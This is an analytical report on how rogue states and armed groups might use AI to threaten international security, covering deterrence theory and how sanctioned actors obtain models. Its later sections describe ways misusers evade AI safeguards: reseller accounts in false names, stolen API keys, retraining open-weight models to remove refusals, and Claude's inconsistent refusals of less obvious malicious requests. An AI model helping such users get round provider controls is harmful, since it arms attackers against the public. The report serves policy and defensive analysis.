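# Rogue States, Armed Groups and the Use of AI to Destabilise International Security

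## What counts as a rogue state, and what stability means

Governments and security researchers worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will let weak or isolated actors do damage that once took the resources of a large state. These actors include governments outside the accepted order, with North Korea as the usual example, and armed groups that have no state. The damage could come through cyberattacks, missiles and drones, biological or chemical weapons, or forged propaganda. Often only the victim would be harmed, but the larger fear is that a small actor's attack could set the major powers against one another. Most of the terms used to discuss these threats are older than modern AI, and the best known, "rogue state", is a political label that people still dispute.

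### The history of the label

"Rogue state" is a mostly American label for a hostile state accused of sponsoring terrorism, attacking neighbours or seeking banned weapons. The Wilson Center's *Rogue states approach counterproductive claims author new book* reports the foreign-policy scholar Robert Litwak's view that talk of "pariah" and "outlaw" states goes back to the 1970s. In a famous speech to the American Bar Association on 8 July 1985, President Ronald Reagan named five "outlaw states" and accused them of using terrorism as a shared strategy (Reagan Library, 1985). He argued that they aimed to disorient the United States, disrupt its foreign policy and divide it from its allies until it retreated from the world. The idea of weak states using disruption against a much stronger one was therefore part of the label from the start. Reagan also called sponsoring such attacks an act of war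 that gave the victim a right to defend itself, so the label carried a claim about what Washington could do in response.

The phrase "rogue state" came into use after the Cold War. An essay from the Hoover Institution traces its first official use to President Bill Clinton, who warned in Brussels about missiles from "rogue states such as Iran and Libya". Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, then set out the doctrine in *Confronting Backlash States* (Lake, 1994), a *Foreign Affairs* article that called on the United States to contain these regimes and eventually transform them. According to *Post–cold War Policy*, in the reference work American Foreign Relations, Lake described regimes that behaved aggressively, were building ties with one another, were run by coercive cliques, could not deal constructively with outsiders, and sought weapons of mass destruction because of a siege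 mentality. If a sense of siege drives the weapons programmes, isolating a regime through containment may feed the behaviour that Lake wanted to stop.

In June 2000 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright replaced the term "rogue states" with "states of concern". She had earlier described rogues as states whose sole purpose was to destroy the international system, according to The Japan Times' *Suddenly no more rogues* (2000). By 2000 that description was hard to reconcile with events. The leaders of the two Koreas had just met, and an unnamed official quoted by the Acronym Institute conceded that some of the countries were not as bad as they used to be. The change was fairly superficial. When reporters asked whether a state could still be a rogue, the State Department's spokesman replied, "If they want to be rogues, they can be rogues", according to American Foreign Relations' *Post cold War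 Policy Rogue states and states of concern*.

The softer term lasted about a year and a half. On 29 January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush told Congress that three states and their terrorist allies formed an "axis of evil" (reprinted in Frontline's *An axis of evil*). The administration's National Security Strategy brought back "rogue states" the same year. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, one of the three. Later speakers coined variations. In 2019 Vice President Mike Pence spoke of a "wolf pack of rogue states" (Bloomberg, *Bush's 'Axis of Evil' Is Now Pence's 'Wolf Pack of Rogue States'*). Lachter (2026), in *China, Russia, Iran and North Korea form 'axis of aggressors'*, describes a book that counts 616 instances of security cooperation among those four countries.

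| Year | Label | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Outlaw states | Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Nicaragua | Reagan Library |
| 1994 | Backlash states | Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq, Libya | American Foreign Relations |
| 2000 | Rogue states, then states of concern | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | The Japan Times |
| 2002 | Axis of evil | North Korea, Iran, Iraq | Frontline |
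| 2019 | Wolf pack of rogue states | Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Bloomberg |
| 2026 | Axis of aggressors | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Lachter |

Only Iran and North Korea appear in every row. In the summer of 2000, observers disagreed about how many rogue states there were. The Japan Times counted seven, O'Sullivan (2000) counted five in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, and Bowen (2000), who thought the change of name overdue, mentioned four in *Rogue States*.

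They could differ because the label has no legal force. The United States keeps a related list that does have legal force, the state sponsors of terrorism. To add a country, the Secretary of State must determine that its government has repeatedly supported acts of international terrorism, according to the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Listing restricts aid, arms sales, some goods with both civilian and military uses, and financial dealings. North Korea was removed from the list in 2008 and was put back in 2017, according to EBSCO's *State Terrorism*. Syria was removed on 24 August 2026 after 47 years, leaving Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list, lifting major investment obstacle* (2026).

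### The criteria, and who escapes them

Writers on the subject usually give four criteria: a rogue state pursues weapons of mass destruction, supports terrorism, severely abuses its own citizens and is loudly hostile to the United States. The White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the 2002 strategy, contains the fullest official version. It adds contempt for international law and threats against neighbours, and it changes the fourth criterion to hatred of the United States "and everything for which it stands". Unlike the other criteria, which concern what a government does to people or plans to do, this one concerns its attitude to a single country.

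Critics object that Washington applied even these criteria selectively. O'Sullivan, then at the Brookings Institution, wrote that no objective criteria had ever defined the term, and that it was useful mainly for rallying domestic support behind hard-line policies. American Foreign Relations says Cuba was labelled a rogue solely because of the influence of Cuban American voters and lobbyists. It adds that Pakistan escaped the label because of its long friendship with Washington, and Syria because American diplomats hoped for its help in Arab-Israeli peace talks. The Japan Times, however, counts Syria among the rogues in the same period, and this inconsistency lends some support to the critics' complaint. The legal list is open to some of the same suspicion. Secretary of State Marco Rubio attributed Syria's removal to its new government's steps away from terrorism, but sources in the Reuters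 report carried by The Straits Times also described a Syrian promise during the talks to cut imports of Russian oil. Their account shows bargaining over a matter unrelated to the legal test, though not that the promise led to the delisting.

Others have applied the label to the United States, its main user. William Blum, in *Rogue State*, and Noam Chomsky, in *Rogue States*, both from 2000, argued that American interventions abroad fit the description better than the conduct of the countries on the list. The charge returned in January 2026, when US forces attacked Venezuela and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro. Mystal (2026) published *The US Is a Rogue State That Deserves to Be Sanctioned*, and the law scholar Leila Sadat called President Donald Trump "a rogue actor" in the International Bar Association's *The new age of aggression*. Turkish leaders have at various times used the term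 for Greece, Armenia, Syria and Israel. Because so many governments and critics apply it to so many targets, the term conveys little more than the speaker's anger at the target.

O'Sullivan proposed classifying behaviour rather than regimes. An observer can then report that a government sold missiles, armed a militia or seized a foreign leader, and judge the act by a rule that binds everyone. In Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026), for example, the head of the institute's international law programme concludes that the operation had no justification in international law, without needing to decide what kind of state the United States is. The same test works for Iran or North Korea. O'Sullivan also saw a practical benefit, since a government can stop a particular activity more easily than it can stop being classed as a rogue.

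One part of the old concept is harder to define by conduct. The 2002 strategy held that leaders of rogue states are more willing to take risks, and that the threat of retaliation is therefore less likely to restrain them. This is a prediction about how particular people will behave under pressure. It may be true of some leaders, but it needs evidence in each case, and calling a state rogue is not evidence.

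### Pariahs, revisionists and the two large powers

The term "rogue state" is often confused with "pariah state" and "revisionist state". A rogue state is one accused of misconduct. A pariah state is one that other countries treat as an outcast, such as apartheid South Africa. A revisionist state wants to change or end the present international system, and may still be on good terms with many countries. North Korea arguably fits all three descriptions, which may be why people use the terms as synonyms.

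Russia and China do not fit the category of rogue state well. Many scholars call both revisionist, and American officials and analysts have occasionally gone further. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called China a "rogue actor" in 2020, and the consultancy Eurasia Group named "Rogue Russia" its top risk for 2023. But both countries have permanent seats and vetoes on the United Nations Security Council, and both have large nuclear arsenals. The political scientist Deon Geldenhuys argued in 1997 that a major power cannot be a pariah, because others cannot isolate it or force it into line. In his speech, Pence called the two "global competitors" and kept them separate from the wolf pack. In the study of AI and disruption, they matter both as partners of Iran and North Korea and as major powers whose relations with the United States a smaller actor might upset.

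Pence also accused the wolf pack of seeking to overturn the international order. Task & Purpose's *Pence Mentions 'Wolf Pack Of Rogue States'* quotes the commentator Daniel Larison, who replied that the five countries' ability to do so was "practically nil". This is hard to dispute as a point about overall power, but disrupting an order takes far less than replacing it, and the worry about AI is disruption.

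### Actors without a state

A non-state actor is an organised group or an individual that is not a government. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has separate headings for drug traffickers, other transnational criminals and terrorism. This report uses four types, which differ mainly in what they want and who supports them.

- **Proxies** fight or act for a state that arms, funds or directs them. The US State Department describes Hezbollah in Lebanon and the al-Ashtar Brigades in Bahrain as working with Iran in this way. A proxy's patron has territory and a government, so a victim has somewhere to send a threat.
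- **Terrorist groups** use violence against civilians for a political or religious end. Some, such as Islamic State, answer to no government.
- **Criminal gangs**, including drug cartels and the crews that lock a company's computers for ransom, want money. A war is usually bad for their business, though they can cause a crisis without intending one.
- **Lone individuals** have no organisation for the police to infiltrate, and no colleagues to help them either. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, planned and carried out the attacks alone.

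The types overlap. The United States considers Hezbollah both a terrorist group and an Iranian proxy. Groups also change. Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, once commanded the Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's branch in the country. He broke with al-Qaeda in 2016 and led the rebels who took power in December 2024.

### Stability, deterrence and attribution

Strategic stability is a condition in which no major power has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for new arms. In an invented example, a government expects to lose 10 cities if it strikes first, 50 if its rival does, and none if neither attacks. It should wait if it thinks the chance of a rival's strike is below one in five, because a fifth of 50 is 10. Now suppose the rival hides missiles on submarines, which would survive any first strike and could be used to retaliate. The government would then lose perhaps 45 cities by striking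 first, so it should wait unless it is more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming, which makes the situation more stable. A technology that could find the submarines would make striking first more attractive again, and the rival would probably respond by building more weapons, which could start an arms race.

A state's estimate of its rival's intentions is the weak point, because a false alarm, or an attack that looks like the rival's work, can make the rival seem more hostile within minutes. When a third party sets off a war between major powers in this way, deliberately or not, theorists call it a catalytic war.

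States try to deter attacks in two ways. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, as when a nuclear power promises to answer a nuclear strike with its own. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, as a locked, reinforced cockpit door discourages hijackers. The 2002 strategy expressed doubt that the threat of punishment would deter the leaders of rogue states, and it leaned towards denial by calling for missile defences.

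Punishment also requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act on it. For example, Reagan said in his 1985 speech that the Central Intelligence Agency had "either confirmed or found strong evidence of" Iranian involvement in 57 terrorist attacks in 1983, but he did not distinguish the confirmed cases from those with only strong evidence. Anyone choosing a target for retaliation would want to know which cases were confirmed.

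### Terms for the technology

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology makes attacking or defending easier and cheaper. In 1914, machine guns and trenches favoured the defender. AI that finds flaws in software is harder to classify, since an attacker can use it to break in and the software's maker can use it to repair the flaw first. The balance then depends on practical matters such as how quickly customers install the repair.

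Uplift means how much more an actor can do with AI than with the other means it already has. A gang that wants to send fraudulent emails in Japanese gains a lot from a fluent AI model if none of its members knows the language, and very little if it already employs a native speaker. Because the same model gives different uplift to different users, a test of what the model can do does not by itself measure uplift. Such a test can also miss the user's lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, without which a user with perfect instructions may still fail in the laboratory.

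Finally, where a model runs affects how far its developer can prevent misuse. A provider-hosted model, such as the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, runs on computers that its provider controls, so the provider can look for signs of misuse and close accounts. An open-weight model, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has numerical parameters that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Its developer cannot monitor how people use those copies or take them back. Distillation blurs this distinction a little, because a developer can train one model on the answers of a hosted model and so copy part of its ability into a model that the original provider does not control.

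## Why a weaker actor would choose disruption

A small state or an armed group that attacks a major power cannot hope to defeat its army, so it must expect to gain in some other way. The standard explanation comes from "The Diplomacy of Violence", the first chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), which distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force means taking something, and it works only for the stronger side. Coercion means hurting an opponent, or threatening to, until the opponent hands the thing over. A weaker side can still coerce, because a strong army can block a weak one but a country's power to hurt its enemy does not reduce the enemy's power to hurt it back. One of Schelling's examples is the Jewish underground in Palestine in the late 1940s, which could not expel the British but caused enough pain and fear to influence their decisions.

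A weaker actor may also want to raise money, stay in power, wreck a peace settlement or weaken a richer rival. How much it gains from hiding its role and from keeping each attack small depends on its goal.

### Coercing a stronger opponent

Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an opponent do something, whereas deterrence aims to stop the opponent from starting something. In his second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, he compared deterrence to laying a minefield and waiting, indefinitely if necessary. Compellence is harder because the side making the threat has to move first, set a deadline and make clear how much it wants. It often has to keep hurting the opponent until the opponent gives way, so it needs a form of punishment it can sustain. It also has to convince the opponent that complying will end the pain, or the opponent has no reason to comply.

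Military threats by weaker states have succeeded more often than one might expect. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The targets complied fully in 41.4 per cent of cases. The rate was 59.6 per cent when the challenger spent less on its military than the target, and 36.2 per cent when it spent more. Sechser's earlier article, *Goliath's Curse* (2010), offers an explanation based on reputation. A state has more reason to resist a powerful challenger because giving in may invite more demands.

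These are simple correlations, and the lower spenders made only 47 of the threats. They presumably made them when they thought they had a good chance of success. At most about a third of the 47 involved a minor power threatening a major one, so we can infer little from the figures about North Korea's prospects against the United States. Sechser also left out armed groups.

Kydd and Walter's *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006) cites a finding that substantial concessions closely followed half of all suicide-bombing campaigns between 1980 and 2003, though the bombing may not have caused them. The paper argues that a government is more likely to yield if it has little at stake, if its ability to retaliate is limited, or if it tolerates losses badly. The United States left Lebanon after the 1983 bombing of its marine barracks, which killed 241 people, because it had only a marginal interest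 there, but after September 11 it invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. North Vietnam succeeded for a related reason. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction to the subject for military officers, it made victory require greater sacrifices than Americans were willing to make.

A coercer benefits from moving in small steps. Schelling described a child who has been told not to go in the water. He puts his feet in from the bank, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and his parents never find the moment at which he clearly disobeyed. A government can test a rival's commitments in the same way, by calling an intrusion an accident if the rival objects and going further if it does not. A series of minor cyberattacks on a port would fit this pattern because no single attack would be worth a war.

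Deniability is less useful in coercion, because the victim has to know who is making the demand. In Sechser's data, threats with a visible show of force succeeded half the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for other threats. A coercer is probably best placed when the victim's government knows who is responsible but cannot prove it to its allies.

### Money and survival

A government under heavy sanctions has unusual reasons to steal. It cannot easily export or borrow, so foreign currency is worth more to it than to other governments, and it has less to fear from new sanctions because most possible ones are already in force. The usual example is North Korea, whose hackers have stolen cryptocurrency on a large scale. Theft is brute force in Schelling's sense. The thief loses nothing by staying anonymous because it has no demand to communicate. Spreading the thefts over many victims also makes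 it less likely that any government will treat one of them as an act of war.

Ransom is a form of compellence, and it raises the problem of assurances again. A gang that locks a hospital's files has to persuade the hospital that it will unlock them if paid. It needs a name known for keeping its word, though it can still hide its members and their location.

Stolen money also helps a ruler pay the officers and officials who keep him in power. For some regimes, the greater danger, or at least the one they talk about most, is foreign invasion. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2025) summarises Kenneth Waltz's view that nuclear weapons are the ultimate guarantee of a state's survival, which other scholars have disputed for decades. The weapons need not make a state stronger than its enemies. Schelling argued that when the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the West stayed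 out because Hungary did not seem worth the risk, regardless of which side would have fared worse.

Nuclear weapons seem to be much less useful for extracting concessions than for deterring attack. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) found that nuclear compellence succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, and *Standoffs*, a book chapter on crisis bargaining, is more sceptical still. So a regime that already has the bomb may want smaller weapons it can actually use, and a regime without one may want them as a substitute. But a secret weapon does not deter anyone. A limited attack that everyone attributes to the regime, but that no one can quite prove it carried out, would show what it can do without giving its enemies a clear reason to invade. This is risky because the victim may decide to remove the regime before it can do worse.

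### Wrecking a settlement, or profiting from disorder

Some attackers want to prevent an agreement between others, a strategy Kydd and Walter call spoiling. The attacker tries to convince one side that the moderates on the other side cannot or will not control their extremists. Kydd and Walter give the example of the Iranian radicals who took American hostages in Tehran in 1979. Three days earlier, Iran's relatively moderate prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, had met the US national security adviser and been photographed shaking his hand. Kydd and Walter think the radicals acted because relations were improving.

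A group that wants to spoil peace talks can benefit greatly from deniability, since it does best if the victim blames the government at the negotiating table. Even a small attack can be enough, because each side has trouble seeing how hard the other is trying to restrain its own extremists and so judges by whether attacks happen.

The last motive is disorder itself. Schelling remarked in the preface to *Arms and Influence* that it is easier to destroy than to create (reproduced in Isegoria, *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power*, 2026). A house that takes several years of labour to build can burn down in an hour. Rich societies have more to lose and depend on more systems that can fail. A breakdown in card payments would cause chaos in London but hardly affect a village that uses cash. An actor that cares about its position relative to a rival can therefore gain from an event that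 hurts both, if the rival loses more.

Wanting damage for its own sake fits badly with Schelling's theory. He thought that causing pain brings no direct gain and helps the attacker only if the victim changes course. Coercion requires a possible bargain, and a victim has nothing to offer an attacker who simply wants the damage. Because this attacker is not seeking a bargain, it can stay anonymous and act in small steps without undermining its aims. The motive may also be rare. Kydd and Walter coded the aims of the 42 groups that the United States listed as foreign terrorist organisations in 2005, and found that 31 wanted to change a regime and 19 wanted territory (some wanted both). The closest to pure destruction was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that hoped to hasten the apocalypse but also wanted to seize power in Japan.

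### The decision as an inequality

An actor that weighs costs against benefits, whatever its motive, should attack if

*pV* − *c* − *aR* − *s* > 0

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of what the actor would gain, *c* the cost of the attack, *a* the chance that the victim attributes it correctly, *R* the loss the actor would suffer from retaliation, and *s* the harm the attack does to the actor's own side. The term *aR* follows the usual treatment of attribution, in which the expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the probability of correct attribution (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, 2020).

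In an invented example, with arbitrary units, *V* is 100, *p* is 0.1, *c* is 8, *a* is 0.6, *R* is 20 and *s* is 2. The attack is then worth −12, so a calculating actor decides not to attack. If AI raises *p* to 0.3 and lowers *c* to 2, the attack is worth +14. If the victim can then credibly raise *R* to 50, the value falls to −4 and the actor again decides not to attack.

| Invented case | *pV* | *c* | *aR* | *s* | Result |
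|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 8 | 12 | 2 | −12 |
| AI only makes the attack cheaper | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 | −6 |
| AI only makes success likelier | 30 | 8 | 12 | 2 | +8 |
| AI does both | 30 | 2 | 12 | 2 | +14 |
| AI does both, and *R* rises to 50 | 30 | 2 | 30 | 2 | −4 |

With these numbers, the change in *p* matters much more than the change in *c* because *p* multiplies a large prize. The result in the last row is also sensitive to *a*. If the attacker can hide well enough to bring *a* below 0.52, the attack becomes worthwhile again, even against the heavier threat.

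The term *aR* needs a correction for states that already have a bad reputation. Baliga and colleagues point out that victims suspect whoever has been most aggressive, which lets other attackers shift the blame. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. A notorious state may therefore suffer for attacks it did not make. Blaming it by default gives it less reason to hold back, because only the extra risk that comes from attacking should deter it. If North Korea in the invented example has a 0.2 chance of being blamed anyway, attacking adds 0.4 to its risk instead of 0.6, and the attack without AI is worth −8 instead of −12.

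### Which terms AI changes

AI most plausibly changes *p* and *c*. The Belfer Center's study-group report on military AI, *Code, Command, and Conflict*, argues that general-purpose models have lowered the barrier for smaller states, which can license a model instead of building one, and that open models increase the damage armed groups can do. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, divide the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity. They judge that AI help with planning will probably raise the first two, but they are less sure about severity because someone still has to carry out the plan in the physical world. They are confident only about the direction of these changes, and even that assumes such actors get hold of capable systems.

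Defenders will have AI too. If their systems bring *p* back to 0.1 in the example, the attack is worth −6 even though it now takes few resources.

AI could raise or lower *a*. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to make support for proxies cheaper and more deniable, but they also write that autonomous systems could erode the deniability that patrons have relied on. AI has little effect on *V*, since getting sanctions lifted is worth about the same to a government whatever means it uses. It also has little effect on *R*, which depends mainly on the victim's arms and political will. The harm to oneself, *s*, depends more on the choice of weapon than on whether AI was involved.

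Lower costs may make attacks less effective as coercion. The Belfer Center paper suggests that cheap autonomous weapons make threats more credible, since a state can project power without a large mobilisation. But Kydd and Walter argue that violence persuades because it is costly to the attacker, and bluffers will not make that sacrifice. By this reasoning, a nearly free attack would show that the attacker can do harm but reveal very little about how much it is prepared to suffer. It could therefore win fewer concessions than an expensive attack that did the same damage. This problem does not arise when the aim is theft, which does not depend on proving resolve.

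### Do such leaders calculate?

The inequality describes someone who calculates, so it may not fit the risk-taking leaders that the 2002 strategy described. But a bad estimate can look like recklessness. In 1996 Osama bin Laden listed the American withdrawals from Beirut, Aden and Somalia as proof that the United States would not fight a long war. He drew the wrong conclusion from real evidence about his opponent's tolerance for losses. A victim may be able to correct that kind of mistake by showing its resolve more clearly. It is less likely to deter a ruler who expects a coup next month, because he has little to fear from retaliation next year.

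Some actions that look reckless may come from different ideas about how threats work. Zatsepina argues that Russian doctrine treats deterrence as continuous, in peacetime as well as war, and as more coercive than Western theory allows. Russia is a major power, but analysts have no better reason to assume that Iranian or North Korean officials share Western ideas about deterrence.

A leader might also pretend to be reckless. Schelling recalled a chemist in Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent* who walks safely past the London police because they believe he would blow himself up rather than submit to arrest. That belief protects him even if he would not do it. Richard Nixon named the idea the "madman theory" and hoped it would frighten North Vietnam into ending the war.

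The evidence that acting crazy works is poor. In Good Authority's *Perhaps Putin thinks acting crazy is a good strategy* (2022), the political scientist Roseanne McManus reported that the press had accused fewer than 8 per cent of the leaders in office between 1986 and 2010 of insanity, even in casual language. Those with such a reputation usually did not get their way. Her statistical study, *Crazy like a Fox*, found that perceived madness harms general deterrence. She accepts, in a later summary of her research with the same title, that it makes threats more believable. But it also makes promises of peace less believable, so opponents see no point in making concessions. McManus thinks this helps to explain why the United States set out to remove Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi instead of compromising with them.

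Her measure comes from major English-language news sources, which may be quicker to call a leader mad when he is already in conflict with the West. That could make the reputation look more harmful than it is. Even so, nothing in her results suggests that feigning madness is a reliable strategy, and it ended very badly for the leaders for whom it failed. It makes more sense to assume that most of these leaders calculate, often with poor information, than that they are incapable of calculating.

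### Reasons for restraint

Many weaker actors depend on a patron, which may give them good reason to hold back even when an attack looks worthwhile. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied policy and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman stopped supplies to the French army until it withdrew. China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade, could apply similar pressure.

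Patrons often want restraint, because they use proxies to avoid a direct war. Kempkey and colleagues cite eastern Ukraine, where Russia worked through local forces from 2014 and kept the conflict below the level of a confrontation with NATO until it invaded openly in 2022. But a client can trap its patron. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, moved many of his best troops to the exposed island of Quemoy, from which they could hardly escape. Schelling thought this left the United States with little choice but to defend the island.

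Attackers also have reason to hold back when they depend on the systems they would attack. A government that steals cryptocurrency needs exchanges that still work and a currency that still has value. Baliga and colleagues note that a country with vulnerable networks is easier to deter, because retaliation in kind would hurt it more. Sanctions that cut a country off from the world economy weaken this restraint, because the country then has less to lose by damaging that economy. An attacker can also lower *s* through careful design. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, infected machines all over the world, but its makers set it to do damage only in conditions that matched the Iranian plant.

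The inequality leaves out another reason to wait because it treats each attack as a single decision. Schelling held that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. An attacker that exploits a secret flaw in a power company's software can expect the company to repair it, after which the attacker can no longer threaten to use it. A calculating actor will therefore wait if the threat is worth more than the attack.

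### Groups that welcome retaliation

The model fails for attackers who want the victim to hit back. American strategy under George W. Bush held that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists, a claim that Trager and Zagorcheva (2006) dispute in *Deterring Terrorism*. The claim is most convincing for the strategy that Kydd and Walter call provocation, in which a group attacks hoping the government will respond with indiscriminate violence and turn moderates against itself. They cite the Basque separatist group ETA. For years its attacks drew repressive measures from Madrid, which mobilised many Basques who had not approved of the attacks. *Do the Means Match the Ends*, a study of terrorist tactics and motives, adds that the backlash can bring a group recruits, foreign sponsors and shelter among sympathetic civilians.

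*R* is negative for such a group because it benefits from retaliation. In the first row of the example, changing *R* from 20 to −20 changes the result from −12 to +12. If the threatened retaliation is much heavier, with *R* at −50, the attack is worth +30. The group also wants a high chance of attribution, so it claims responsibility, and it prefers a spectacular attack to a series of small ones.

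Provocation works only against some governments. Kydd and Walter argue that it needs a government capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government willing to commit genocide would destroy the population the group hopes to recruit from, while one that strictly observes the law will not overreact. Democracies may be more vulnerable than other states, because voters want to see action and cannot see quiet infiltration and arrests.

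Splitting *R* in two partly repairs the inequality. One part is the harm to the group's own leaders and fighters, which most groups would rather avoid, and the other is the harm to bystanders, which brings in support. Kydd and Walter likewise advise governments to find and destroy the attackers and their immediate backers while sparing the people around them. That takes very good intelligence, and it becomes harder when a group mixes its aims, as al-Qaeda probably did on September 11, when it may have hoped both to wear the United States down and to provoke it into a war.

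## How sanctioned states and armed groups obtain AI

The leading AI companies try to keep attackers from obtaining their models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not offer them in Iran, Russia or China, and American sanctions forbid most business with North Korea. Attackers can get around these barriers by reaching a hosted model through a middleman, downloading an open-weight model, copying a better model by distillation, smuggling in chips to train or run their own, or getting help from a friendly state.

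### Hosted models through middlemen

Much of the evidence about hosted models comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Users in excluded countries often bought access from resellers, who kept large pools of accounts in false names. Others used access keys stolen from a legitimate business. One reseller had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Some users did not go through a reseller, including an Iranian spyware developer who opened free accounts.

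A user who reaches a commercial model through its provider or a reseller gets one of the best models available to the public and needs no special hardware. This costs little, but the user gives up a great deal of secrecy because every request passes through the provider's computers and often the reseller's as well. Anthropic found resellers that saved their customers' exchanges and sold them. It also found that a group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen had returned to Claude within hours of an apparently failed rocket test to work out what had gone wrong.

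A hosted model may also refuse to help. Claude turned down nine in ten of the spyware developer's openly malicious requests, but it refused less consistently when the purpose was less obvious. Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology were more effective. They restricted one researcher planning bird flu experiments to the company's weakest models, which by the company's own estimate provided mainly clerical help.

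Account bans have limited effect. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company does not sell it. The operator was back within days. A ban like this inconveniences the user, but it also leaves the provider with information to pass to governments, which may be more useful than the interruption.

A common proposal would require AI providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. Anthropic can now demand proof of identity from accounts that look suspicious, and it wants to reserve its most advanced help with biology for users it has vetted. Identity checks should deter casual misuse, but they are weaker against someone using an API key stolen from a real company, because the company would pass the check.

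On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the licence requirement as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one.

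The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. The day after the order was issued, the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, a model that any business can download. The order did not cause the release, since training a model takes far longer than a day, but Z.ai could now advertise a product that no government could switch off. The episode also showed that a provider that cannot tell foreigners from Americans will have trouble telling an Iranian officer from other foreign users.

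### Open-weight models on the actor's own machines

No provider can ban someone who runs an open-weight model themselves. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians published an unusually concrete example involving Kimsuky, a hacking group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean intelligence agency. In logs from servers that Kimsuky used to control its malware and test new tools, Genians found traces of three programs for running language models locally: Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. Files that Ollama creates when it first starts showed that someone had run the program and not just downloaded it. A GPT4All database showed that someone had also set that program up to answer questions from a collection of documents. Genians thinks a spy service could use such a system to sort through stolen files.

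The group seems to have been at an early stage. It had saved Korean-language tutorials on machine learning and collected components for building AI into its own software. Genians found no large training datasets or newly trained models, and concluded that the group was learning to use existing AI, not building its own. The group also still used ChatGPT, translating its questions from Korean into English. Using ChatGPT alongside a local model makes sense, because the local model keeps secret documents off foreign servers, while ChatGPT probably gives better answers to ordinary technical questions.

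The cost of running a model locally depends mostly on its size. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters and takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Holding it in memory takes 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, and running it requires additional memory. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the 13 chips cost about $400,000. A government or a large cartel can easily afford this, but a lone individual would probably have to rent a machine or accept a smaller, less capable model.

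As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* describes Chinese and American models as nearing parity. The comparison leaves out models that the American labs do not offer to the general public, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

The gap seems to matter to users. The operator whom Anthropic banned in May made the effort to return to Claude even though free alternatives existed. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and its Chinese rival DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. This evidence is weaker because both companies also wanted Claude's answers as training data.

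A lag of some months between closed and open models gives only brief protection. If a closed model gains a dangerous capability in January and open models are eight months behind, anyone with enough hardware can use that capability in September. Defenders can use the time to repair software or prepare vaccines if they know what is coming. For many purposes the lag does not matter, because an actor only needs a model that is good enough for the task, and a year-old model can write a convincing fraudulent email.

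A user who has a model's parameters can retrain it until it stops refusing, so the developer's safeguards do not last long. The user still needs other help, such as engineers to connect the model to other software and the tacit knowledge to use its advice. Kimsuky's tutorials suggest that even a professional hacking group had to work at this.

Some actors use a hosted model to build a system that then runs without it. A consultant who was probably working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a national surveillance platform, but the finished product relied on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant and acknowledged that the ban did not affect the platform. Before Anthropic closed their accounts, the weapons engineers in Yemen had likewise built simulation software that worked offline. Providers therefore gain a lot from catching misuse early, since a late ban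 may only stop actors from using the hosted model to maintain a system they have already built.

### Distillation

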